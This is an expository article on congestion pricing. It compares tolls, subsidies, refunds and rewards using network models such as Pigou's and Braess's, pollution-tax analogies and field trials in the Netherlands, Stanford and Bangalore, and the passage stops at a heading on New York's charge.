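The usual argument for leaving tolls out of total latency is that someone can use the money. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, consider the case where the payments are lost to drivers. Refunds might be impractical, or the "toll" might be a deliberate delay, which nobody can refund. The planner then wants to minimise travel time plus tolls.

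By this measure, the marginal-cost toll never helps drivers in a network with affine latencies and a single origin and destination. The proof compares full traffic with half traffic:

1. Take the Nash flow without tolls and halve the traffic on every road. Under the toll, a road with half its former traffic has a perceived cost of 2a(f/2) + b = af + b, which is its latency at full traffic without the toll.
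2. The halved flow is therefore a Nash flow under the toll, and each driver in it bears exactly as much as with full traffic and no toll.
3. Each driver's cost in a Nash flow never falls when total traffic grows. With full traffic, the toll therefore leaves drivers no better off than they were without it.

Tolls can leave drivers much worse off. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) points out that if Pigou's network carries at most 1/2 unit of traffic, everybody already takes road 1, which is optimal. The marginal-cost toll changes nobody's route but doubles each driver's total cost, counting both delay and toll. The subsidy on road 2 is harmless here because nobody collects it.

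Some tolls can leave drivers better off even if the revenue is never returned to them. In Braess's network, each driver's travel time is 2 without tolls. The marginal-cost toll cuts travel time to 3/2, but each driver pays 1/2, so time plus toll is still 2. A toll of 1/2 on the middle link alone also cuts travel time to 3/2, and nobody pays it because nobody uses that link.

That toll effectively closes the link. Cole and colleagues prove that in affine networks with one origin and destination, even the best tolls help drivers no more than closing the right roads would. Roughly, this is because drivers' costs change in proportion to small changes in a toll. If a small increase in a toll hurts drivers, a small decrease helps them, so the planner can keep adjusting the toll until it is zero or the road is empty. Closing one of several parallel roads never helps drivers, so tolls in a network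 of parallel roads can't help them unless they get the money back.

The best tolls or closures can reduce drivers' costs by a factor of up to 4/3 in affine networks, as in Braess's example. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within any factor below 4/3 of the best possible, and charging nothing already guarantees a factor of 4/3.

With steeper latency functions, tolls can reduce drivers' costs far more than closures can. Cole and colleagues construct networks with n junctions where costs under the right tolls are lower than under any closures by a factor of n/2, rounded down. Latencies in these networks rise almost like steps, so a toll can hold traffic just below the point where a road clogs.

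Subsidies don't raise the same problem for drivers, who as a group gain both the saved time and the payment if the subsidy reduces total latency. But whoever funds the subsidy may lose more than the saved time is worth.

### Balancing the budget

A planner can avoid both a surplus and a deficit by having drivers pay each other. On parallel roads, the planner can charge drivers on each road the average travel time in the optimal flow minus that road's travel time. In Pigou's network the average is 3/4, which gives a toll of 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 on road 1 and a subsidy of 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 on road 2. Each driver's travel time plus toll or minus subsidy then equals the average, and total tolls equal total subsidies.

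The only network-agnostic mechanism that balances the budget in every network is one that never charges or pays anything. In a network with a single road, the budget balances only if the incentive is zero at every level of traffic. Because the mechanism sets each road's incentive from its latency function alone, the incentive must also be zero on any road with the same latency function in any other network.

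A planner who knows the optimal flow can balance the budget by rescaling. With the bridge in front of Pigou's network, total latency is 10.75, and under the marginal-cost toll drivers bear a total of 11 in latency and tolls. Setting λ = 10.75/11 lowers that total to 10.75, so tolls and subsidies cancel. Most of the toll revenue then goes back to drivers as a payment of about 0.23 each for crossing the bridge.

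In *Transfer Implementation in Congestion Games*, Arieli (2014) uses the two payments of 1/4 as an example and points out that they balance only once traffic has settled. If everyone is still on road 1, the planner collects 1/4. If three quarters of the drivers move to road 2, the planner loses 1/8.

Arieli therefore proposes transfers in which the money collected equals the money paid out at every stage. In Pigou's network, every driver would pay 1/4 into a pot, and the drivers on road 2 would share it. With traffic evenly split, each driver on road 2 receives 1/2, for a net gain of 1/4. If a quarter of the drivers take road 2, each receives 1, which attracts more drivers to it. If three quarters take it, each receives 1/3, and some go back to road 1. The even split is the only Nash flow, and drivers who keep switching to better routes will reach it.

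The payment per driver grows without limit as road 2 empties, so Arieli suggests capping it. Arieli states the theorem for any network without loops that has one origin and one destination. But the proof in the 2014 paper relies on the traffic on all roads adding up to 1, which is true only when the roads are parallel. A slightly different scheme also works in the other networks. The planner charges each driver once on entry and gives each subsidised road its own pot, equal to its fixed subsidy times its optimal traffic.

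The same idea can help when the congestion is among transport providers. Jalota and Tsao (2026), in *Informal and Privatized Transit*, study minibus drivers who choose which routes to serve. Drivers crowd onto lucrative routes and compete for the same passengers, while other neighbourhoods get no service. In the worst case, this halves the drivers' combined profit. It can cut the number of passengers by more than half if some routes earn much more per passenger than others.

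Jalota and Tsao prove that self-financing tolls and subsidies can make any chosen allocation of drivers an equilibrium. The planner works out what drivers on each route would earn under that allocation, then uses tolls and subsidies to bring everyone to the average. Suppose the total number of drivers is scaled to 1, and a tenth of them can serve all the passengers on route A for a combined profit of 1, which doesn't grow if more drivers join. On route B, up to nine tenths of the drivers can each earn 1. If all drivers choose route A, each earns 1 and has no reason to leave. In the best allocation, a tenth of the drivers earn 10 each on route A, and the rest earn 1 each on route B. The average is 1.9, so the planner charges each driver on route A 8.1 and pays each driver on route B 0.9. The tolls total 0.81, which exactly covers the subsidies.

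This allocation is the only equilibrium if every passenger is profitable and passengers strictly prefer the minibus to their alternative when there is no wait. However, the planner has to observe which routes drivers serve, which Jalota and Tsao say is difficult in informal transit. They also consider regulating fares, which is easier to enforce. The right fares can bring the number of passengers almost to its maximum, but they can't reduce the worst-case loss of half the profit.

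Equal refunds can weaken a toll when the number of users is finite, because each user gets back part of their own payment. *Maximizing social welfare in congestion games via redistribution* (Naroditskiy and Steinberg, 2015) shows that a planner can return the surplus so that the outcome approaches the best possible one as the number of users grows.

Users could also pay each other. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies games in which players can promise each other money beforehand, on condition that the recipient follows an agreed strategy. With sufficient enforcement, these promises can support a socially optimal outcome in any finite game, including atomic congestion games, and the payments always sum to zero. But someone has to check what each player does, whereas a toll or subsidy requires only that drivers on a given road pay or receive the posted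 amount.

### Refunds for richer and poorer drivers

Tolls are often unpopular because people with less money are more likely to end up on the slow road. Suppose half the drivers in Pigou's network value an hour at $10 and the other half at $40, and let the slow road take an hour. The toll on road 1 can be anything from $5 to $20. In each case the $40 drivers take road 1, which now takes half an hour, and the $10 drivers take road 2. The costs below include the value of travel time:

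| Incentive | $10 driver bears | $40 driver bears | Planner collects per driver, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $40 | $0 |
| $5 toll on road 1 | $10 | $25 | $2.50 |
| $20 toll on road 1 | $10 | $40 | $10 |
| $5 toll, refunded equally | $7.50 | $22.50 | $0 |
| $20 toll, refunded equally | $0 | $30 | $0 |
| $5 subsidy on road 2 | $5 | $20 | −$2.50 |

Without a refund, no toll in this range helps poorer drivers, but a low toll greatly helps richer ones. *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier "Inequity Theorem" that generalizes this result. If everyone travels between the same two places and values time in proportion to income, any unrefunded toll increases inequality.

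To see why, measure each driver's loss in hours of their own income. Without tolls, every driver loses the same number of hours. With tolls, a driver loses the route's travel time plus the toll divided by their value of time. On any given route, a richer driver therefore loses no more hours than a poorer one, so the same is true when each takes their best route.

Refunds can reverse the effect. Jalota and colleagues first set each group's refund so that its members bear the same cost as before the toll. They then divide the remaining money, which equals the total value of the time saved, equally among all drivers. In the example, this saving is $10 per driver. With a $20 toll, refunding $10 to every driver achieves this. With a $5 toll, the planner would have to pay each poorer driver $10 and charge each richer driver another $5 regardless of route. Either way, the poorer drivers bear no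 cost and the richer ones bear $30. The same dollar gain is a larger share of a smaller income, so inequality falls below its level before the toll.

The scheme works in any network, as long as the tolls reduce the total value of the time drivers spend travelling. In *Pareto-improving congestion pricing and revenue refunding*, Guo and Yang prove that this condition is also necessary if refunds are to make every driver better off. Jalota and colleagues look for refunds that reduce inequality as much as possible without harming anyone. If inequality is measured by the Gini coefficient, the best refunds raise the lowest incomes first. These schemes also minimise the total cost of travel time, so the planner doesn't have to trade efficiency against equality.

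Refunds can't remove every inequality that travel causes. In one example, richer drivers have their own road, with a travel time of 1/2, and poorer drivers travel through Pigou's network, which takes 1. If no richer driver ends up worse off, the poorer group can gain at most the 1/4 that better routing saves. Its members are then left with a burden equivalent to a travel time of 3/4, which is still a larger share of their income than 1/2 is of the richer drivers' income.

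The planner also needs to know each driver's income, value of time, origin and destination, because refunds in the general scheme depend on them. Jalota and colleagues assume that the planner has all this information. Since an individual's value of time is hard to observe, Guo and Yang also study refunds that are the same for everyone who travels between the same two places. In the two-road example, such refunds are enough to make both groups better off at any toll from $5 to $20.

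The Cato Institute's *Can Tolling Help Everyone?* reports that a carefully designed toll on only some of a highway's lanes can help everyone.

A subsidy goes directly to the poorer drivers, because they are the ones who accept the slower road for money. In the example, a $5 subsidy on road 2 halves both groups' costs without the planner needing to know anyone's income. But the subsidy costs $2.50 per driver on average, and whether it reduces inequality overall depends on who pays the taxes that fund it. If the planner charges all drivers equally to fund it, the poorer group's cost comes to $7.50 and the richer group's to $22.50, the same as under the $5 toll with an equal refund.

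## What if people can choose whether to travel?

Tolls and subsidies stop being equivalent once the cost of a trip affects how many trips people make. With fixed traffic, only the ranking of routes matters. But people deciding whether to travel compare the perceived cost of the trip with what it is worth to them. A subsidy lowers that cost, so it attracts trips that cost society more than they are worth. A toll avoids this problem unless it is too high.

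Total latency is no longer a good measure, because it would be lowest if everybody stayed at home. Economists instead use social surplus, which is the value of all trips to the people who make them, minus the travel time. Tolls and subsidies still cancel out in this total.

### The cost of one more trip

In the optimal flow of Pigou's network, half a unit of traffic uses road 1 and the rest uses road 2. One more driver should take road 2, which takes time 1 however many people use it, so the extra trip costs society 1. Under the marginal-cost toll, a traveller bears a cost of 1 and makes the trip only if it is worth at least that. Under the equivalent subsidy of 1/2 on road 2, a traveller bears only 1/2, so people also make trips worth between 1/2 and 1, each at a loss to society.

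To calculate the loss, suppose that the number of trips is 1 + ε(1 − p) when each traveller bears a cost of p. Without incentives p is 1, so there is one unit of traffic, as before. The elasticity of demand at that point is ε, so a 1% rise in cost reduces the number of trips by ε%.

The subsidy attracts ε/2 extra trips. Each takes time 1 and is worth 3/4 on average, so the total loss is ε/2 · 1/4 = ε/8. Better routing of the original traffic saves 1/4, which leaves a net gain of 1/4 − ε/8. The toll gains the full 1/4 whatever ε is. Each driver's travel time plus toll is 1, the same as without the toll, so nobody changes their decision about whether to travel.

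A planner who knows the elasticity can do better with a smaller subsidy. The best one is 1/(2 + ε), which gains 1/(4 + 2ε):

| Elasticity ε | Extra trips, subsidy of 1/2 | Net gain, subsidy of 1/2 | Best subsidy | Net gain, best subsidy | Net gain, toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.455 | 0.227 | 0.250 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.250 |
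| 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

With an elasticity of 0.4, the extra trips cancel a fifth of the time saved by better routing. They also raise the planner's bill from 0.25 to 0.35, because all the extra trips use the subsidised road.

In any network, the marginal-cost toll makes each driver bear what one more trip costs society. Rescaling the toll multiplies the cost drivers bear by λ, so only λ = 1 leads to the right number of trips. In Pigou's network, any other value causes a loss of ε(1 − λ)²/2, as long as enough people still travel to fill road 1 to its optimal level. A toll of 1/4 on road 1 combined with a subsidy of 1/4 on road 2 corresponds to λ = 3/4, and its loss is a quarter of the pure subsidy's.

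Refunds can cause the same problem. If the planner returns toll revenue only to people who travel, the refund makes each trip cheaper, so more people travel. To avoid this, the planner has to pay the refund whether or not people travel.

### Rewards and charges at a bottleneck

Rewards for travelling at a different time can also attract extra trips. Rouwendal and colleagues study this effect with a bottleneck model that builds on the economist William Vickrey's work from 1969. In the model, commuters either queue or arrive too early or too late.

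In the numerical example, 9,000 commuters pass a bottleneck that lets through 3,600 cars per hour, so the rush lasts two and a half hours. An hour in the queue costs a commuter €7.50, arriving an hour early costs €3.75, and arriving an hour late costs €15. The first commuter arrives two hours early and the last half an hour late, both without queueing, while anyone who arrives exactly on time has queued for an hour. Each of these commuters bears a total cost of €7.50, as does everyone in between, so nobody wants to switch to another time.

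The best time-varying toll peaks at €7.50 for arriving on time, so each commuter still bears a cost of €7.50. The equivalent reward, which pays up to €7.50 to those who arrive first and last, removes the queue just as well but leaves commuters with no net cost. If the number of commuters can change, the reward therefore draws many more people into the rush, even though each additional commuter costs society at least €7.50 by making the rush longer.

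Rouwendal and colleagues therefore consider rewarding only some commuters. Those who pass early or late receive a reward that varies with time, and the others travel in a shorter central period, where they queue without a reward. Anyone may join either group, so the cost of a trip must be the same in both. Rewarding more people shortens the central queue, which lowers this cost for everybody and attracts new commuters.

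With a straight-line demand curve, their formulas imply that the best share of commuters to reward is 1/(1 + ε). The resulting gain is a fraction 1/(1 + ε + ε²) of what the best toll achieves:

| Elasticity ε | Best share to reward | Gain as a share of the toll's | Gain if everybody is rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 81% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 71% | 64% | 44% |
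| 0.8 | 56% | 41% | −44% |

Rewards lose little of their benefit when demand is modestly elastic, but generous rewards can do harm when it is more elastic. At an elasticity of 0.8, rewarding everybody is worse than doing nothing. If demand were perfectly elastic, new commuters would replace every driver the reward moved out of the central period, and no reward could help.

A payment that changes by the minute may be impractical, so Rouwendal and colleagues also study flat amounts. Drivers either receive a flat reward for passing outside the central period or pay a flat toll for passing within it. Neither scheme removes the queue completely, because the price of passing drops suddenly when the central period ends, so many drivers set off at once and wait in line. With a fixed number of commuters, the best flat toll and the best flat reward are both €3.75, and each achieves 53% of the gain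 from the time-varying toll.

They also consider a feebate, which charges drivers in the central period and pays the money to those who travel outside it, and a two-level toll, which charges everybody but charges more in the central period. With the same parameters and a straight-line demand curve, their formulas give these shares of the time-varying toll's gain:

| Elasticity ε | Flat reward | Feebate | Flat toll | Two-level toll |
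|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 48% | 53% | 57% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 43% | 52% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 19% | 36% | 52% | 61% |

The two-level toll does best because the planner can spread out arrivals by adjusting the difference between its levels, and limit the number of trips by adjusting the levels themselves. With a flat toll, the planner has only one number to adjust for both purposes. The feebate spreads arrivals well, but makes the trip cheaper on average than it was without incentives.

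Rouwendal and colleagues still see a use for rewards and feebates where the public won't accept tolls, especially during roadworks or large events. Temporary schemes seem suitable because people probably have less time to start making new trips in response.

### The entry argument

Environmental economists had the same debate about pollution decades earlier. A factory that receives 10 cents for every pound of sulphur it doesn't emit has the same reason to cut back as one that pays 10 cents for every pound it emits. Allen Kneese and Blair Bower concluded in the 1960s that the choice between subsidy and tax made no difference to how the economy uses its resources. But a subsidy raises the profits of a polluting industry and a tax lowers them, which affects how many firms the industry attracts. Oates and Baumol (1975), in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, report a formal proof that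 subsidies lead to more firms, more output and a lower price than taxes do. They add that total emissions under subsidies could plausibly be higher than with no policy.

Kohn, in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, explains how this happens in the simplest case, where emissions are proportional to output. A numerical example shows the steps:

1. A firm spends 1 + y² to produce y units of a good, and each unit causes one unit of emissions. The average cost is lowest at y = 1, where it equals 2, so competition drives the price to 2. If buyers spend 200 in total whatever the price, there are 100 firms and 100 units of emissions.
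2. The government pays any firm 0.36 for each unit by which its emissions fall below 1. Producing another unit now means giving up 0.36, so firms produce less.
3. The payments make the industry profitable, and new firms enter until the profit is gone. Each firm then produces only 0.8, but the price has fallen to 1.96 and there are about 128 firms. Total emissions are 102.

Every original firm has cut its emissions by a fifth, yet the industry pollutes more than before. A tax of 0.36 per unit would instead raise the price to 2.36 and leave about 85 firms, with 85 units of emissions. Similarly, when the elasticity is above 1/2 in Pigou's network, the subsidy of 1/2 gets the original traffic to use the roads better but raises total latency, because so many more people travel.

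Total emissions can fall rather than rise if smaller firms pollute less per unit of output, if new entrants drive up the cost of scarce managers, or if firms can install equipment that reduces emissions. Kohn credits the first two cases to Stuart Mestelman and adds the third. Some models also favour payments for other reasons. In *A Note on the Symmetry between Bribes and Charges*, Plott and Mestelman (1968) describe one with incomplete information in which a payment leads to the best outcome and a tax doesn't, though they warn that such results depend on the model.

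Even when emissions fall, the subsidy usually leaves the industry too large. Cropper and Oates (1992), in *Environmental Economics*, explain that prices have to guide both how much each firm pollutes and whether it operates at all. To decide correctly whether to operate, a firm has to bear the whole cost of its emissions. Likewise, a subsidy can lead drivers to the right road but still give them too little reason to stay at home.

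### Can the planner pay only existing users?

Excluding newcomers from the subsidy may not change anything by itself. Suppose that only the original drivers in Pigou's network can collect 1/2 on road 2. They move there until road 1 takes just 1/2, and a newcomer can then use road 1 for free. Each newcomer who does so pushes another original driver onto road 2. For elasticities up to 1, the traffic, the extra trips and the planner's bill are the same as if everybody were eligible.

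A better scheme combines a payment to existing users with a charge for everybody. Cropper and Oates describe Gene Mumy's 1980 version for pollution. Each existing firm pays a tax on emissions above a baseline and receives a subsidy at the same rate for cutting emissions below it. New firms have a baseline of zero, so they pay for everything they emit. An existing firm keeps its right to the payments even if it closes, and can sell that right.

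This last rule is essential because a firm that had to stay open to collect the money might keep operating at a loss to society. Pezzey (2006), in *Neither the rock nor the hard place*, compares the baseline to a government bond. Each year, the holder receives the tax rate times a fixed number of tonnes, regardless of how much the holder emits. Pezzey (2003), in *Emission Taxes and Tradeable Permits*, argues that economists disagree about the long-run efficiency of such schemes because some treat the baseline as property and others treat it as a subsidy for firms that produce.

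In Pigou's network, the planner could charge the usual toll of x on road 1 and give each original driver a daily payment of 1/2, whether or not they travel. Making a trip then costs everyone 1, so the number of trips is right. Original drivers who keep travelling are as well off as under the subsidy, since the daily payment halves their total cost. The planner spends 1/2 and collects 1/4 in tolls, for a net cost of 1/4, the same as the subsidy with fixed demand.

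Ferguson and colleagues suggest another combination, in which users pay a fixed fee to opt in and receive the subsidy as a rebate on it. With a fee of 1/2 per trip and a rebate of 1/2 on road 2, drivers on road 1 pay 1/2 and the others pay nothing, which is the same as the toll. The fee has to apply to every trip, because a yearly membership fee would deter some people from joining but wouldn't discourage members from travelling more.

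### How people inflate their baselines

Some schemes pay people for doing less than usual and never charge them. The planner then has to estimate what each person would have done without the payment. Electric utilities have a lot of experience with this, because many pay customers to use less power on days when the grid is under strain. They often base the estimate on a customer's average use on recent ordinary days, so customers can earn more by using more power on ordinary days.

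*Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules* (Ellman and Xiao, 2021) works out how strong this temptation is when customers don't know which days will bring a rebate. Suppose the rebate is r per unit, the baseline is the average of the last n ordinary days, and customers lose money if they use more than the baseline on a rebate day. Using one more unit today raises the baseline by 1/n for as long as today counts towards it. If M is the expected number of rebate days in that period, the extra unit earns r · M/n.

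When every day has the same chance q of being a rebate day and the season is long, M is nq/(1 − q), so the extra unit earns

r · q/(1 − q).

The length of the baseline period makes no difference, because a longer period dilutes the effect of each day but also makes each day count towards more rebates. If one day in five brings a rebate, an extra unit on an ordinary day earns a quarter of the rebate. A commuter who receives €4 for each peak trip below such a baseline would effectively earn €1 for every extra peak trip on an ordinary day.

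Ellman and Xiao cite randomised trials and legal settlements as evidence that customers may manipulate baselines. The planner could prevent this by measuring everyone's behaviour once, before announcing the scheme. But this baseline goes out of date as people move house or change jobs, and the method may not work a second time.

Baselines also waste money when nobody cheats. Suppose a commuter drives in the peak on half of all days, at random, which gives a baseline of half a trip. On days without a peak trip, the commuter is half a trip below the baseline and collects half the reward. If there is no penalty on the other days, the commuter receives an average of a quarter of the reward per day without changing behaviour. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020) cites a case study in which inaccurate baselines alone led a utility to pay out at least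 half of its revenue in rebates. An article in Greentech Media, *Peak-Time Rebates*, argues for charging more for electricity at peak times instead, which requires no baseline.

### When a toll deters useful trips

A toll equal to marginal cost deters only trips that are worth less than they cost society. A higher toll also deters useful trips, which is a danger if the planner raises tolls to cope with drivers who weigh money differently. In Pigou's network, rescaling the toll with λ = 2 makes traffic less sensitive to such differences, but a driver with sensitivity 1 then faces a total cost of 2 per trip. With an elasticity of 0.4, 40% of the trips disappear, although each was worth more than it cost society. The resulting loss of 0.2 is four times the loss under the subsidy and cancels most of the 0.25 gained from better routing.

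The universal toll with κ = 10 would be far worse, because it would raise the cost of a trip to about 11, and with this demand curve nobody travels once the cost reaches 3.5. The planner can solve the problem by refunding 10 for every trip. Drivers on road 2 then pay nothing overall, and those on road 1 pay 20x − 10. The cost of a trip is 1 again, whatever the driver's price sensitivity, and traffic still splits almost evenly.

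But the refund has to be accurate. If the planner pays back 10.5 instead of 10, a driver with sensitivity 1 bears only 1/2, and the scheme attracts as many extra trips from such drivers as the plain subsidy does. The planner can therefore use large tolls without knowing how drivers value money, but only if it knows what a trip should cost.

Even a toll at the usual marginal-cost level can be too high for a large user. A haulage firm that accounts for half the traffic on a road already bears half the delay that its lorries cause, but a toll designed for small users charges the firm for the whole delay. Collinge and Oates (1982) identify a related problem with pollution taxes. If each additional unit of a firm's emissions does more harm than the last, a uniform tax equal to the marginal harm leads to too little output.

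The same can happen when something else already holds back demand. A monopolist already produces too little, so a pollution tax might do more harm by reducing output than good by reducing pollution. Cropper and Oates cite estimates that this loss is typically small compared with the benefit of cleaner air. On a privately owned road, the owner's toll may already exceed the delay a driver causes. An additional public toll would then make matters worse.

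Finally, people who avoid a toll may switch to a congested road that has no toll, slowing down the traffic there, rather than stay at home. In a 1996 paper that Rouwendal and colleagues cite, Ralph Braid found that the best time-varying toll at a bottleneck with such an alternative begins and ends as a subsidy. Attracting more drivers at the start and end of the rush is useful because it takes them off the other road.

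## Do real travellers respond to rewards and charges as the models assume?

Real travellers respond to both rewards and charges, often strongly, but nobody has shown that a reward and a charge of the same amount have equal effects. The models assume equal effects whenever they replace a toll with a subsidy. They also assume that an incentive still works after the novelty has worn off, and that travellers keep adjusting until they reach a Nash flow.

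Most field studies test only part of what the models assume. They usually pay people to travel at a different time or leave the car at home, not to take a different road. They also tend to involve a few hundred or a few thousand people, a small share of the traffic, so travel times hardly change and the studies can't show what would happen if everybody adjusted.

### Paying commuters to avoid the rush hour

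The Dutch programme Spitsmijden ("peak avoidance") began in 2006 with a trial on the A12 motorway from Zoetermeer to The Hague. Ben-Elia and Ettema report in *Rewarding rush-hour avoidance* that the 341 participants normally drove to work in the morning rush at least three times a week. Participants earned a reward for each day they didn't drive between 7:30 and 9:30, whether they drove earlier or later, used other transport or worked from home.

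The trial ran for two weeks without rewards, ten weeks with them and a final week without. The 232 participants who chose money received €3 a day for three weeks, €7 a day for four weeks, and up to €7 a day for another three weeks, depending on how much of the rush they avoided. The organisers randomised the order of these three rewards. The other 109 participants chose to earn a smartphone.

*Expanding Traveler Choices through the Use of Incentives*, a collection of examples from the US Federal Highway Administration, reports that participants made 46% fewer rush-hour car trips when offered €3 and 61% fewer when offered €7. The extra €4 therefore reduced trips by only another 15 percentage points. This is consistent with the models if some people can easily change their plans and others can't, because the flexible ones switch for a small reward and the rest only for a much larger one. Ben-Elia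 and Ettema found that participants who had discussed flexible hours with their employer avoided the rush more often, while those who had to drive children somewhere responded less to the €7 reward.

The participants were volunteers, and the trial had no control group, although other drivers on the road didn't noticeably change their behaviour. The measured effect may be too small because about 30% of participants had practised avoiding the rush during the first two weeks, which served as the baseline.

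Later programmes offered much smaller sums. From 2012 to 2014, Stanford University ran CAPRI, which built partly on Insinc, an earlier programme for public transport in Singapore. Drivers with a campus parking permit earned 10 points for arriving or leaving in the hour before or after the peak. They could exchange 100 points for $1, which made a trip worth 10 cents. They could also use their points in a game with prizes of $1 to $50, and 87% did so, according to FHWA.

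About 30% of the eligible car commuters joined. The share of their trips in the peak hour was 21% lower in the morning and 13% lower in the evening than for Stanford traffic as a whole. But people who already travelled off-peak had the most to gain from joining, so this difference overstates the effect. The changes FHWA reports among participants are small. Early commuters travelled about a minute earlier on days when a trip earned triple points, and late commuters who had won a prize in the past week travelled about three minutes later.

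The game's popularity is hard to reconcile with the models' assumption that only the size of a payment matters. Many people seem to prefer a small chance of $50 to a certain 10 cents, so a planner might get a larger response from the same budget by running a lottery.

The same idea had earlier worked well at Infosys, a technology company in Bangalore. Employees who arrived early on the company's buses earned credits for a weekly draw, with prizes from about $10 to $240. Over six months in 2008 and 2009, the number of commuters who arrived before 8:30 doubled, and the average morning commute fell from 71 to 54 minutes. Both changes are measured against the period before the scheme, and the company also rescheduled many of its buses to meet demand for earlier arrivals.

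### Do incentives change people's routes?

The Zoetermeer trial was designed not to reward route changes. Cameras covered the other roads out of the town, so nobody could earn a reward by switching to one of them. CAPRI didn't reward route changes either. These programmes support the bottleneck models, in which people choose when to travel, more directly than Pigou's network.

Two later Dutch trials did allow route changes, because their purpose was to keep traffic off bridges during roadworks. At the Hollandse Brug, near Amsterdam, 2,975 people could earn €4 for not driving across between 6 and 10 in the morning, and another €2 for not driving across at all that day. On average, their peak crossings fell by about 40%, from 2.1 to 1.3 a week. Travel outside the peak accounted for 18 percentage points of the drop, other routes for 9 and other modes of transport for 6. At the Moerdijk bridge,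 near Rotterdam, 28% of the participants who changed their behaviour took another route and 15% changed their departure time.

Even when participants respond strongly, a scheme can have little effect on traffic if few people take part. The Hollandse Brug scheme aimed to remove 1,000 to 1,500 cars from the morning peak. It removed about 250 at first, or 1.5% of the flow, and later 425.

The clearest test of routing is Kreindler's (2024) *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, an experiment with 497 drivers in Bangalore. An app tracked their trips by GPS and deducted charges from a prepaid account. For 254 of them, Kreindler drew a small circle on each driver's usual route and charged 80 or 160 rupees for driving through it. They could avoid the charge by taking a detour that was 3 to 14 minutes longer. Their choice closely resembles the one in Pigou's network, except that the experiment was far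 too small to change travel times.

Each driver faced the charge for one week, and Kreindler randomised whether this was the first week or the fourth. In the first week, drivers in the charged group took a detour on 40% of trips to work, compared with 12% for drivers not yet charged. Across both groups, the charge raised detour use by 27 percentage points.

Kreindler's main estimate is that these drivers were willing to pay 595 rupees to save an hour, or 3.6 times the average wage in the sample. Estimates for rich countries are usually between half the wage and the full wage. But Kreindler's figure depends heavily on how well the drivers understood the charges. In a phone survey, about half of those facing charges didn't remember features of their own scheme. If each driver had a 50% chance of ignoring the charges, the estimate falls to 29 rupees per hour.

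These two readings imply very different price sensitivities. If the low value is right, attentive drivers care roughly 20 times as much about money, relative to time, as the main estimate suggests, while the others don't react at all. Very large tolls would then no longer be guaranteed to remove almost all waste. But drivers would probably be more attentive to a permanent charge than to a one-week experiment.

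Drivers also overestimated how much time a detour added. On average, they estimated 13.6 extra minutes, compared with 6.5 according to Google Maps. A planner who relies on measured travel times would therefore set too small a toll or subsidy to move such drivers onto the longer road.

### Do the changes last?

The evidence on what happens after a scheme ends is mixed. In the models, traffic should return to its old pattern once the incentive disappears, because nothing else has changed.

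| Scheme | What people could change | During the scheme | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoetermeer, 2006 | Time, mode | 46% to 61% fewer rush-hour car trips | Roughly the old level in the final week |
| BART Perks, San Francisco, 2016 | Time of train trip | Peak-hour travel under the bay down 10.9% | 35% of the avoided peak trips stayed off-peak over four months |
| Dutch A2 motorway, 2017 | Time, mode | 746 fewer cars in the peak each day | About 650 avoided trips a day |
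| Bangalore route charge | Route | Detour use up from 12% to 40% | About 20% over the next three weeks |

Participants' survey answers in the Zoetermeer trial didn't match their behaviour. Rush-hour driving had largely returned to its earlier level by the final week, but in a survey several weeks later, only about 14% of participants said they had gone back to their old behaviour. About half said they had changed their driving times and would continue, but the trial didn't track anyone long enough to check whether they did.

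In Bangalore, Kreindler found that the effect lasted just as well among drivers who had already used a detour before the experiment, which suggests habit. Some of the lasting effect might also come from drivers discovering a route they hadn't known. Switching routes appears to cost a driver about 82 rupees each time, or half an hour's wage, on top of any difference in time and money.

If drivers tolerate a slightly worse route to avoid switching, traffic can settle in a pattern that isn't a Nash flow in the usual sense. A planner may then need a larger incentive to move people than to keep them where they are. This could make temporary subsidies cheaper than the models suggest, but a planner would need much longer follow-up than three weeks to rely on that effect.

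### How much would the best charges save?

Kreindler also charged some drivers according to when they left. For three weeks, they paid a rate per kilometre that rose over an hour, stayed at its maximum of 12 or 24 rupees for an hour, and then fell. Other drivers received only information about their trips, and a control group received neither charges nor information.

Drivers who travelled before the morning peak left 3 to 4 minutes earlier on average under the charges. The higher rate led drivers to shift trips to cheaper times, which reduced a measure of their daily exposure to the charge by 13%. The lower rate had a smaller and statistically uncertain effect, and information alone had no significant effect. The number of trips hardly changed, but participants lost money on days without a trip, so the experiment can't show whether a charge would keep people at home.

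The estimates imply that commuters dislike changing their schedule almost as much as sitting in traffic. If leaving an hour earlier saved them 165 rupees, the average hourly wage, they would leave only 3.8 minutes earlier on average. If it saved them twice as much, they would leave 8.9 minutes earlier.

Kreindler simulated a citywide equilibrium using these preferences and GPS data on how traffic slows the roads. The best charges would cut the average trip from 37.5 to 35.0 minutes. Commuters would gain 8.9 rupees per trip, or 2.3% of their total costs, after accounting for the inconvenience of travelling at other times and assuming they got all the revenue back. If total costs exclude the time that trips would take on empty roads, the reduction is 5.7%, compared with 50% in the standard bottleneck model that Rouwendal and colleagues also build on.

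The gain is small partly because delay in Bangalore rises linearly with traffic density. Drivers are willing to move only to nearby times, when an extra car causes almost as much delay as before. If delay rose more steeply, with an exponent of 1.5 instead of 1, the gain would be almost five times as large. It would also be larger if drivers could choose between two routes that differ in how much delay each extra car causes. Bangalore's roads and the drivers' schedules therefore limit the gain, and would do so for a reward as much as for a charge.

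### New York's charge

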